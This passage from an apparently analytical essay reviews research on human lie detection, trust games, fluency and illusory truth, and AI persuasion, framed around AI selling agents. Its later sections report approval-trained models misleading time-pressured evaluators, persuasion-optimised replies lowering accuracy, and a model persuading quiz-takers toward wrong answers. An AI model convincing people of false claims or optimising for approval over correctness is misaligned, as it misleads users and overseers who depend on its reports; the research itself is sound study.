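But a judge who always answers "honest" never stops a fraud, and missing a fraud may cost more than rejecting an honest offer, for example if a fraud takes $900 and a lost bargain costs $50. Both errors lower the percentage of correct answers by the same amount.

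Experiments support the straight-line relationship that the formula predicts. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, that varied the share of honest messages in a live task. Accuracy rose in line with that share each time. This happened whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether they knew the speaker or not.

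Most other research has used an even mix of lies and truths, as was the case for 343 of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses those data using truth-default theory and examines what the even split implies for truth bias and for the gap between accuracy on truths and on lies. The familiar 54 per cent accuracy figure depends partly on that split and would be different in a market where most sellers are honest. The d′ of about 0.2 does not depend on the mix, provided that accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same.

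Bond and DePaulo point out that liars can choose where to lie, and should prefer places where people are most trusting. A market with a long record of honest dealing would attract swindlers for that reason, so it may not stay as honest as its record suggests.

### Why people fail: the lens model

A popular explanation for this poor record is that people look for the wrong things. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 was that they avoid eye contact. *Deception detection research*, a paper on the philosophy of testimony, criticises the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker for basing a theory of when to believe people on such folk ideas. If the explanation were right, a designer could improve human anchors by teaching them to ignore demeanor cues (how people look, sound or behave) and use better cues.

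Hartwig and Bond tested the explanation with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgments based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor judging from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. In this model, the judge looks at the truth through the cues a liar gives off, as if through a lens. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its use is its correlation with judges' verdicts. Amount of detail, for example, has a validity of −0.20, because lies contain somewhat less detail than truths. Its correlation with verdicts is −0.37, so judges are right to treat less detail as a sign of lying, but they rely on it more than they should.

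The belief that liars avoid eye contact had little influence on people's verdicts. Eye contact had a correlation of −0.15 with verdicts of deception, weaker than most of the 66 cues examined, and of zero with actual lying. Judges were much more affected by whether a statement was plausible and whether the speaker sounded uncertain or ambivalent. Across the 57 cues with data on both lying and verdicts, the cues associated with lying tended to be the ones associated with verdicts of deception (a correlation of 0.59). But the average cue was nearly three times as strongly related to verdicts as to actual lying.

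To find out what limits accuracy when people combine several cues, Hartwig and Bond split it into three factors:

accuracy = predictability of lies × predictability of verdicts × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The left side is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the truth, not the percentage of correct answers. On the right, 0.36 is how well a statistical formula predicts lying from the cues, and 0.63 is how well another formula predicts the judges' verdicts from the same cues. The match, 0.93, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It would be low if people relied on the wrong cues.

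Weak cues limit accuracy more than the way judges use them. If judges relied on each cue exactly as much as it indicates lying, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If they also applied the cues with complete consistency, it would reach 0.36, the most these cues allow. In other fields where researchers have used the lens model, cues predict the outcome much better, at 0.80 on average. If cues predicted lies that well, judges with the same habits would score about 0.47.

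People say they watch the eyes to spot lies, but their judgments mostly follow cues that do have some connection with lying. They fail because those cues are weak, so telling them to watch for different behaviour would not help much. The common claim that they fail because they watch demeanor is therefore mostly wrong. Levine's dismissal of cues is consistent with this. He finds that people differ greatly in how honest they seem, through a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, and that this has little to do with how honest they are.

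The 0.93 needs some caution because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing the other numbers rather than measuring it. The division assumes that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. If the errors are modestly related, to the degree found in other fields, the match is between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high.

Seeming incompetent was the cue most strongly correlated with being judged deceptive (0.59), but competence was almost unrelated to actual lying (−0.02, from only 90 speakers). A voucher who mistook incompetence for dishonesty would suspect an honest but clumsy seller and believe a polished fraud.

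### High stakes and gut feelings

Judges tell lies from truths only slightly better when speakers are motivated to be believed. In 20 experiments that varied this motivation, the advantage was about 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature, judges got 53.4 per cent right with unmotivated speakers and 53.9 per cent with motivated ones. Critics object that laboratory lies are trivial, and that a swindler facing prison might show signs of strain that a student lying about liking a film would not. Bond and DePaulo note that detection rates were still within a few points of 50 per cent in studies of lies told by murderers and lies told during criminal interrogations.

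Motivation had a clearer effect on suspicion. Judges believed 57 per cent of messages from unmotivated speakers and 53 per cent of those from motivated speakers. Bond and DePaulo interpret this as a sign that people who badly want to be believed look like liars even when they are honest. An honest small supplier desperate for the clinic's order could therefore be distrusted as much as a fraud.

Another objection is that people detect lies without knowing it, and that asking them for a verdict loses the information. Some evidence supports this. Hartwig and Bond cite a meta-analysis in which judges felt more confident after watching someone tell the truth than after watching someone lie, whichever verdict they gave. In a study of close relationships, people's explicit verdicts were inaccurate, but they reported more suspicion while watching lies than while watching truths.

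Hartwig and Bond recommend more research on such reactions but expect little improvement from them, because intuition relies on the same weak cues as conscious judgment. An unconscious process might use signs that researchers have never measured, in which case the 0.36 ceiling would be too low. Even so, if the pharmacist cannot express a feeling as a verdict, she would find it hard to pass on to a stranger's buying agent.

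A third response is to have people rate only how detailed a statement is and ignore everything else. They might do better this way if they are bad at weighing many faint cues together. In experiments of this kind, judges who were free to use any cue performed near chance, while ratings of detail alone separated true statements from false ones. This method improves how people read the message and requires neither outside evidence nor a view of the speaker.

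The rule's scope is less certain. In Hartwig and Bond's data, detail has a validity of only 0.20, so relying on it alone would do no better than the average judge, at 0.21. The rule should work best when an honest person is remembering a real event and a liar has to invent one. A liar who learns of the rule can also add detail.

### Evidence and questioning

The strongest objection is that the experiments remove what people actually use to catch liars. Bond and DePaulo make this point about their own data. The judges must decide on the spot, without knowing what the speaker stands to gain or being able to ask anyone else. When people describe how they discovered a lie in their own lives, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say that the discovery took days, weeks or months, and that it came from physical evidence or another person. Levine adds confessions as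 another source.

Knowledge of the situation can help even before such evidence turns up. Levine cites experiments he published with J. P. Blair and Allison Shaw in 2010, in which judges became more accurate when they could compare what a speaker said with the context. Suppose a selling agent promises delivery by Friday from a factory in a port closed by a strike. If the clinic's owner knows about the strike, she can doubt the promise without being good at reading people. Anderson (2015), in *putting the detective work in lie detection*, reports Levine's advice that anyone can use a search engine to compare what somebody says with what is known.

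Some questions can also help. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe a person who has been questioned than one who gives the same answers unprompted, but their judgments are no more accurate. A pharmacist who reports that she "asked the seller some tough questions" may therefore have become more confident without becoming more accurate. In later experiments with Blair and David Clare, published in 2014, Levine found large effects from questions chosen to draw out informative answers.

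Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 experiment that shows how such a question works. All the suspects had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. In some interviews, the interviewer first revealed that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Liars and truth-tellers then both gave plausible explanations, such as that they had moved it while looking for something, and judges could not tell them apart. In others, the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase. Many liars denied having been near it, which the fingerprints contradicted.

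The clinic's owner could do the same when arbitrating between the price-comparison agent, which reports two missed deliveries, and the selling agent, which denies them. If she has the courier's records, she should ask the selling agent to list last month's deliveries before she mentions what the records contain. Without the records, she would have to choose between two conflicting accounts with a d′ of about 0.2.

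Some methods of questioning work without outside evidence. In a 2008 experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order. Lying already takes mental effort, and the extra load made the differences between liars and truth-tellers more visible, so judges became more accurate. Paying attention to the speaker helped here, but only after the interviewer had made lying harder. The method depends on limits of human memory and attention that a selling agent may not share.

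Most of the larger gains in accuracy, then, depend more on the judge's access to facts than on skill at reading character. If the pharmacist has kept invoices, delivery dates and a note that the seller once returned an overpayment, her opinion can draw on information that no stranger could get from the seller's messages. But if she shared those records, a buying agent could use them without needing her opinion of the seller.

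## What impressions of trustworthiness track in other people

A seller can tell the truth in every message and still decide to keep the clinic's $900 once it arrives, so premise 2 also requires people to judge who will behave well when cheating is profitable. Researchers test this skill by giving people a chance to cheat each other for real money and asking others to predict who will cheat.

### Games that measure behaviour

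The trust game resembles the clinic's purchase. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which two strangers start with 12 Swiss francs each. One, the trustor, can send 10 francs to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples the money, and the trustee decides how much of the 30 francs to send back. If the trustee returns half, the trustor ends with 17 francs and the trustee with 27. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustor ends with 2 and the trustee with 42. The amount returned measures how trustworthy the trustee is, at least in this situation.

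In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, paid each player 90 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 points and the defector got 160. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player may defect out of greed or fear that the other will defect. Defecting is therefore weaker evidence of bad character than keeping the money in the trust game, where the trustee has nothing to fear from the other player.

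### Judging from photographs

Jaeger and colleagues photographed 31 trustees with neutral expressions and recorded how much money each returned. They then had 131 students play as trustors, 56 of whom saw only the original photographs. These 56 students were more likely to send money to people whose faces they found trustworthy, but no more likely to send it to the trustees who returned more.

Over 31 rounds, the students earned 257 francs on average. They would have earned about 260 by deciding at random and 310 by never sending anything, because the average trustee returned only 6.78 of the 10 francs sent. Knowing how trustees generally behaved would have helped the students more than seeing every face did.

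People might also send money out of politeness, without expecting it back. To rule this out, the researchers paid 266 other students to predict how much each trustee returned. Their predictions were also unrelated to the trustees' behaviour, whether the photographs showed only the face or included the hair.

Some earlier studies found an accuracy of about 55 per cent. Jaeger and colleagues object that many of these used the same set of photographs, and that some used only the faces that previous judges had assessed most accurately. The one exception in their own data is that when the first group of students rated the faces after the game, their ratings rose very slightly with actual trustworthiness, but the second study did not replicate this. Their studies also had few trustees, and all the participants came from one Swiss university's pool.

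Lohse and colleagues got a similar result with the Prisoner's Dilemma. They showed 300 people in Spain 20 photographs each, told them half showed cooperators, and paid them for correct guesses. The raters were right 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They recognised 53.7 per cent of the cooperators and 47.9 per cent of the defectors, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Raters told to answer within five seconds did slightly better than those told to wait, but the difference could easily be luck.

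The best raters got 16 out of 20 right, but one or two of 300 people would probably do as well by tossing coins. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.17, close to the 2.24 expected from pure guessing, so there is little sign of a gifted minority whom a designer could recruit to vouch for others.

### A video against a gender label

A neutral photograph leaves out movement and expression, which might reveal more. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed 94 students in the seconds before they played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who both chose "Split" got $5 each. If only one chose "Take All", that player got $10 and the other got nothing. If both chose it, neither got anything. The researchers then asked 422 people online to guess each player's choice. Raters saw either a silent clip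 of two or three seconds, a still from it, only the word "male" or "female", or only an identification number.

Raters who had a clip, a photograph or a gender label predicted cooperation better than chance. But the clip helped no more than the photograph, and the photograph no more than the label, even though raters spent about eight seconds on each clip and under two on each label. Their success came largely from a stereotype, as they correctly expected women to cooperate more than men. They predicted that 64 per cent of women and 44 per cent of men would cooperate, and 86 and 61 per cent actually did.

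A stereotype of this kind can improve a rater's score without helping the rater tell which men will cheat. A rater who marked every man as a cheat would have wrongly accused most of them. Raters also showed little skill overall, recognising 59.8 per cent of cooperators and 44.8 per cent of non-cooperators (d′ of about 0.12). At these rates they were right about 56 per cent of the time, while guessing "Split" for every player would have been right 74.5 per cent of the time.

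The raters then learned what each player and partner had done in the first round, and guessed the second. Accuracy improved in every group, including the group given only identification numbers. Seeing the player now helped too, perhaps because a face is easier to interpret when you know something the person has done.

### Talking before the game

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments in which people meet. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. They still predicted one another's choices better than chance.

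In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the original and two other replications. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator. This is a d′ of 0.4 to 0.5, about twice the figure for detecting lies. But the results varied a lot. One of the three new experiments found no accuracy, and another found an odds ratio of 4. The estimate leaves out players who openly said they would defect, whom their partners always believed.

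Suppose the pharmacist had this level of skill and met 100 sellers, 10 of them frauds. If she endorsed 80 per cent of the honest sellers, she would also endorse about 65 per cent of the frauds. About 8 per cent of the sellers she endorsed would then be frauds, compared with 10 per cent of all sellers. That improvement is real but too small to justify the clinic paying $900 in advance.

Even this skill may depend on what people talk about. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Afterwards they guessed how their partners had played toward them, and got 109 of 206 guesses right, compared with the 108 expected by chance. Students who know about the game can discuss it and make promises, and listeners may learn something from how others respond.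 If so, a voucher would learn more by asking a seller about advance payments than by having a pleasant conversation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in length and other ways.

Over 90 per cent of the students in Manson and colleagues' experiment made the same choice toward both partners. Their behaviour was consistent enough to predict, at least within one session, yet their partners failed to predict it. This weakens the objection that a single choice in a laboratory may be such a poor measure of character that even an excellent judge would score badly.

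### What draws trust

People often agree on which strangers look trustworthy, and Jaeger and colleagues showed that these impressions depend partly on the shape of the face. For the other 75 trustors, the researchers used software to shift each trustee's face 30 per cent of the way toward a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking model. The odds of sending money were 2.7 times higher for the trustworthy-looking version, although both versions represented the same person, who returned the same amount.

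In Lohse and colleagues' experiment, raters expected more cooperation from people with symmetrical faces, from women with more feminine features and from men with less masculine ones. None of these features was related to what the people in the photographs had chosen. Raters also expected more cooperation from older people, and age was the only feature that correlated with real choices, although everyone pictured was between 20 and 34.

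Impressions of trustworthiness also depend on similarity to the judge. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work in which how closely a trustee's face resembled the investor's predicted how much the investor risked. People also assume that others will act as they do. In the small-talk experiment, 87 per cent of guesses about a partner matched the guesser's own move toward that partner. The students moved before they guessed, so some who defected may have justified it by assuming that their partner had defected too. In either case, the guesses reflected the students themselves more than their partners. An honest pharmacist who judges sellers this way would tend to believe they are honest.

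Charm may also lead people to trust manipulative partners. Manson and colleagues found that students expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation, after controlling for the students' own moves. The result was not significant in every version of the analysis.

### Living up to one's looks

Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, found that students with more trustworthy-looking faces told the truth more often in a game. The researchers photographed 90 business students two days before the game, and online judges rated how trustworthy they looked. In the game, each student drew a card marked "high" or "low" and told another student, truthfully or not, which it was. A student who was believed earned 10 points for a truth and 20 for a lie. Each student played with ten others.

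Slepian and Ames suggest that people come to behave in line with how others treat them. Someone whom strangers have always trusted, for example, comes to expect trust and tries to deserve it. Their data fit this account. Students with trustworthy-looking faces expected others to believe them more often, those who expected belief planned to be more honest, and those who planned to be honest usually were. But the researchers did not manipulate anyone's expectations, so they could not show that one step caused the next.

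The correlation between how trustworthy students looked and how honest they were was 0.22, so looks accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in honesty. Even that figure relied on averaging the ratings of 30 judges, which cancels out much of their individual error. Judging by how closely the raters agreed, a typical judge's ratings alone would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with honesty. Attractive students won more trust in the game but were no more honest.

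If the explanation is right, it applies only to those whom others have treated according to their faces over time. An AI selling agent whose owner chose its portrait yesterday has no such history.

### A face against a record

Rezlescu and colleagues measured how much a face matters when people also have better information. They used a computer to generate pairs of faces, with a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version of the same character. In a trust game where participants saw only the face, they invested an average of 61.9 units out of 100 in the trustworthy-looking versions and 43.7 in the others, or 42 per cent more in the trustworthy-looking ones. When the researchers repeated this with larger real stakes, the difference was 40 per cent.

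In another experiment, participants also saw a chart of how often each trustee had returned money. They now gave trustworthy-looking trustees only 6 per cent more money, 45.2 units against 42.4. Trustees with a good record received 67.4 units on average and those with a bad one 20.7, a gap nearly 17 times as large as the one due to the face.

The faces still had some influence, although they carried no useful information. The researchers had also designed the records to be clearly good or clearly bad. A real seller's history of three deliveries, one of them late, would be harder to interpret, so looks might matter more. Even so, a platform could reduce the influence of looks just by putting a clear delivery record next to the seller's picture.

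### Signals that are hard to fake

In 1988, Frank proposed a theory of why people might be able to recognise cooperators, which Manson and colleagues describe together with similar work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In this theory, emotions such as sympathy and gratitude lead people to be generous even against their own interest. The same emotions also cause signs in the face or voice that are hard to produce at will. Observers can therefore use these signs to predict generosity, which lets cooperators find one another and avoid being exploited.

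Schniter and Shields cite a simpler example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a gene gives people both a green beard and a tendency to cooperate with others who have one. These people would prosper together until a cheat found a way to fake the beard.

A sign of honesty can become useless once dishonest people learn to fake it. Suppose 80 of 100 sellers are honest, and 90 per cent of the honest sellers but only 10 per cent of the dishonest ones show a certain sign. Of the 74 sellers who show it, 72 are honest, or 97 per cent. If all 20 dishonest sellers learn to copy the sign, 92 sellers show it and 72 of them are honest, or 78 per cent. A buyer who insists on the sign is then slightly less likely to find an honest seller than one who picks at random, whose chance is 80 per cent, and also turns away the eight honest sellers who lack it.

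A sign can be hard to fake and still be uninformative. People cannot easily change the shape of their skulls, but in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments faces gave no indication of who would return the money. Rezlescu and colleagues call facial structure "unfakeable" but do not claim that it reveals character, only that any feature that did would have to be hard to copy. The term also depends on having a body. They generated all their faces with software, and the owner of an AI sales agent could use similar software to give it whichever face attracts the most money.

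Critics doubt that emotional signs could remain reliable even among humans. Manson and colleagues argue that if faking is hard, evolution will favour any mutation that makes it easier. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the result as an arms race between reading others and deceiving them. Frank argued that people should put more effort into scrutiny when cheats cause larger losses. By the same logic, cheats should put more effort into deception when cheating is more profitable. Software gives the deceiver an extra advantage, because the owner of a selling agent can perfect its manner once and use it on thousands of buyers, while each buyer has to examine the seller separately.

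In a 2012 experiment, which Manson and colleagues later tried to replicate, pairs of students talked for five minutes, either in person or by text chat, and then played a game in which each could give tokens to the other. Those who had met in person predicted their partner's gift more accurately. The researchers looked through recordings of the meetings for gestures that might explain this. No single gesture predicted how many tokens a student gave, but a set of four did. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their face, crossed their arms and leaned back gave fewer tokens.

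The researchers then replaced one partner with a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. It talked with 64 people for ten minutes each, making the four gestures with about half of them and other gestures with the rest. People who saw the four gestures found the robot less trustworthy. The less they trusted it, the fewer tokens they expected from it and the fewer they gave it. They liked it just as much as the others did, so the gestures seem to have affected trust in particular.

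This confirms that people respond to the gestures, which the lens model calls cue use, but not that the gestures reveal anything, which it calls cue validity. The evidence for validity comes from the student conversations, where the researchers chose the four gestures after comparing many with the results. When Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures in their small-talk recordings, they predicted neither who defected nor whom others expected to defect. That study used a different game and group size, but a sign that stops working after such changes would be of little use to someone vouching for others.

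Even if the gestures do reveal something in humans, they revealed nothing about the robot. On Frank's theory, the same emotion makes a person generous and produces the visible sign of that generosity. But an operator selected the robot's gestures on a screen, and they had no connection with how many tokens it would give. The operators could make the robot seem more trustworthy just by leaving out four gestures.

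## Fluency, confidence and length as grounds for belief

A selling agent usually has no body language and reaches the pharmacist and the clinic's owner through text, so premise 4, that agents cannot easily produce the signs people respond to, has to hold for language above all. People respond to how easily a text reads, how sure it sounds and how much it contains, and a language model can adjust all of these with almost no effort.

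### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) define processing fluency as how easy something feels to process. A sentence may feel easy because it is clearly printed, rhymes or is familiar to the reader. People seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart, and they tend to take the ease as a sign that the sentence is true.

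Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, and others were in fainter colours such as yellow. The students judged the statements in easily visible colours true more often, although colour was irrelevant to their truth. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people thought "birds of a feather flock together" was more accurate than the same saying with "conjointly" at the end. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list other things that can make a statement easier to process, including print fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

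Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013), in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, explain the mistake in two steps. People first attribute the feeling of ease to whatever they are thinking about. A teacher marking a neatly written essay, for example, attributes it to the quality of the work. They then interpret the ease according to the question they are answering, taking it as a sign of truth when judging truth or of fame when judging fame. People can correct the first step. When researchers told markers that legible handwriting makes an essay feel easier to read, the handwriting stopped affecting the marks.

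### Repetition

Researchers have studied repetition far more than print or rhyme. In the usual experiment, people read a list of statements and later judge the truth of a second list, which mixes some of those statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies, with 31,184 participants in total. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If the ratings of repeated and new statements form bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

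Repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact copies, though few studies tested them. A seller could therefore register a hundred agents and have each praise its gloves in different words, and a buyer who reads them all may find the praise more credible. Personhood credentials would make this harder.

General warnings that some statements might be false did not detectably change how much repetition made statements seem true. Asking people to judge each statement when they first read it reduced the effect to 0.10, which is not reliably above zero, but this protection seems to fade after about two days. Marking particular statements as false, for instance through feedback or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average, so that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones.

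Fluency may not explain all of this. Ye and colleagues describe a rival theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between a statement's concepts in memory and so makes the statement seem more coherent. The studies of print and rhyme are better evidence that ease alone affects belief, but the effect of colour was only about a third as large as that of repetition.

### When the rule works

Trusting what reads easily can be sensible. *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) found that how quickly something comes to mind can be a useful guide to quantities in the real world. Large cities, for example, appear in the news more often than small ones, so someone who guesses that the more familiar city is larger will often be right. Greifeneder and colleagues cite a later review by Herzog and Hertwig as evidence that fluency is a valid cue more generally. They add that experiments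 make fluency look less reliable than it is, because researchers deliberately separate the ease of a statement from its truth to test whether people rely on ease.

People also seem to learn from experience what ease means. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw statements whose truth they knew. For one group, all the easily legible statements were true and all the faint ones false, and they later judged legible statements true more often. For another group the pairing was reversed, and they later judged faint statements true more often. What participants learned from legibility also affected how they judged repeated statements. An earlier paper, *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, reports similar experiments in which the meaning people gave to ease depended on what it had predicted. People may normally link ease with truth because the two have gone together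 in their experience.

Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to work out when the rule is justified:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people are justified in believing fluent statements, meaning those that are easy to process, as long as more than half of the statements they encounter are true. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true, P(true | fluent), then equals P(true), the share of true statements among those a person encounters.

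That is a weak justification, because fluency contributes nothing in this case. A reader who believed every statement would do at least as well. In Reber and Unkelbach's illustration, 90 per cent of fluent statements are true, and people accept 60 per cent of them whether they are true or false, so their d′ is zero. They are right 58 per cent of the time, but would be right 90 per cent of the time if they believed every statement.

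Fluency helps a reader separate true claims from false ones only if true claims are more fluent. Reber and Unkelbach suggest two reasons why they might be. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false figure. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily. A third reason is the effort that clear writing used to take. Before language models, a clear account of customs rules for medical gloves usually came from somebody who had taken the trouble to understand them. Similarly, Hashimoto could once tell from a plausible code change that its author had studied the project.

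### What changes when a model does the writing

Suppose the clinic's owner reads 100 claims from sellers who write their own messages, and 80 of the claims are true. Sellers who know their business write more clearly, so 60 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones are well written. She then sees 48 well-written true claims and 6 well-written false ones. Of the well-written claims, 89 per cent are true, compared with 80 per cent of all claims, so she is right to give well-written claims more credit.

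Now suppose all the sellers use a language model, which writes 95 per cent of claims well whether they are true or false. She sees 76 well-written true claims and 19 well-written false ones, so a well-written claim is true 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a badly written one. If she still gives extra credit for good writing, she will be too confident in nearly every claim she reads.

The result is worse if only the dishonest sellers use the model, as with any sign of honesty that dishonest people learn to copy. A well-written claim is then true only 72 per cent of the time, while 32 of the 33 badly written claims are true. She would do better to trust the badly written claims, at least until the dishonest sellers noticed and had the model write badly too.

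Unkelbach's participants learned to reverse the rule, but they knew which of the training statements were true. The owner will find out that the gloves never arrived, but she may never learn which of a seller's statements about its suppliers, certificates or other customers were false. Telling markers about handwriting helped, but telling readers that a machine wrote the text may not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

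### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A model's explanation might still help readers judge whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's own confidence from data users do not normally see, the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

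To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50 per cent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 to 60 per cent, while the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

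Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. At telling right answers from wrong ones, people scored 54 per cent when they saw a long explanation and 57 per cent when they saw only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is A", a difference that could easily be chance. So a seller's agent that adds three sentences about its quality checks may gain credibility even if those sentences give the buyer no way to check anything.

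Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, and were much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Developers could use this finding to make a model's explanations more informative, but a dishonest seller could also exploit it by removing every expression of doubt.

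The experiment's design limits how far its figures apply elsewhere. The researchers chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so the answers were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and most participants knew little about the subjects. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also long out of date. A specialist reading about her own field might do better, which could help the pharmacist judge claims about medicines but not claims about a stranger's warehouse.

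### Votes and training on approval

Length also influences people who compare answers side by side. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 2024 the site's operators estimated how much length and formatting, such as headings and bold type, affected the votes. Length had the largest effect, and adjusting for both changed several models' rankings. Some longer answers are better, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the preference is a mistake.

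Developers have used similar judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. If people mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, this process rewards the model for being convincing.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed this in a 2024 experiment with short programming problems and questions about long passages. After training, evaluators working under time limits approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The models were small even for 2024, so the figures are a poor guide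 to current models.

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), has since tested what happens when developers select replies directly for persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to select the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Unlike training on approval, this method targeted a change of opinion and left the underlying model unchanged.

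With open models from Meta's Llama family, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It increased the opinion shift produced by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a swindler would not need a frontier developer's help to get a persuasive agent.

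OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference. The GPT-4o of March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so approval training may or may not be the reason.

Falsehood itself does not seem to have made claims more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. More checkable claims went with more persuasion, and conditions that produced more claims often produced less accurate ones. A dishonest agent might gain little from lying about policy in itself, but it would also lose little by doing so.

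### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Mistakes are easier to count on quiz questions, which have right answers, than in political opinions, which people may change because they heard good arguments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either a person paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers assigned the partner at random to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

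| Chat partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it was truthful, and lowered it more when it was deceptive. If a partner argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, people would average about 69 per cent with Claude and 70 per cent with a human, roughly the same as they scored alone. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also beat the human persuaders at deception, but not at truthful persuasion.

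Participants became more careful with Claude's advice as the questions went on. On the first question, they followed it about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this gap shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent, with no similar drop for human persuaders.

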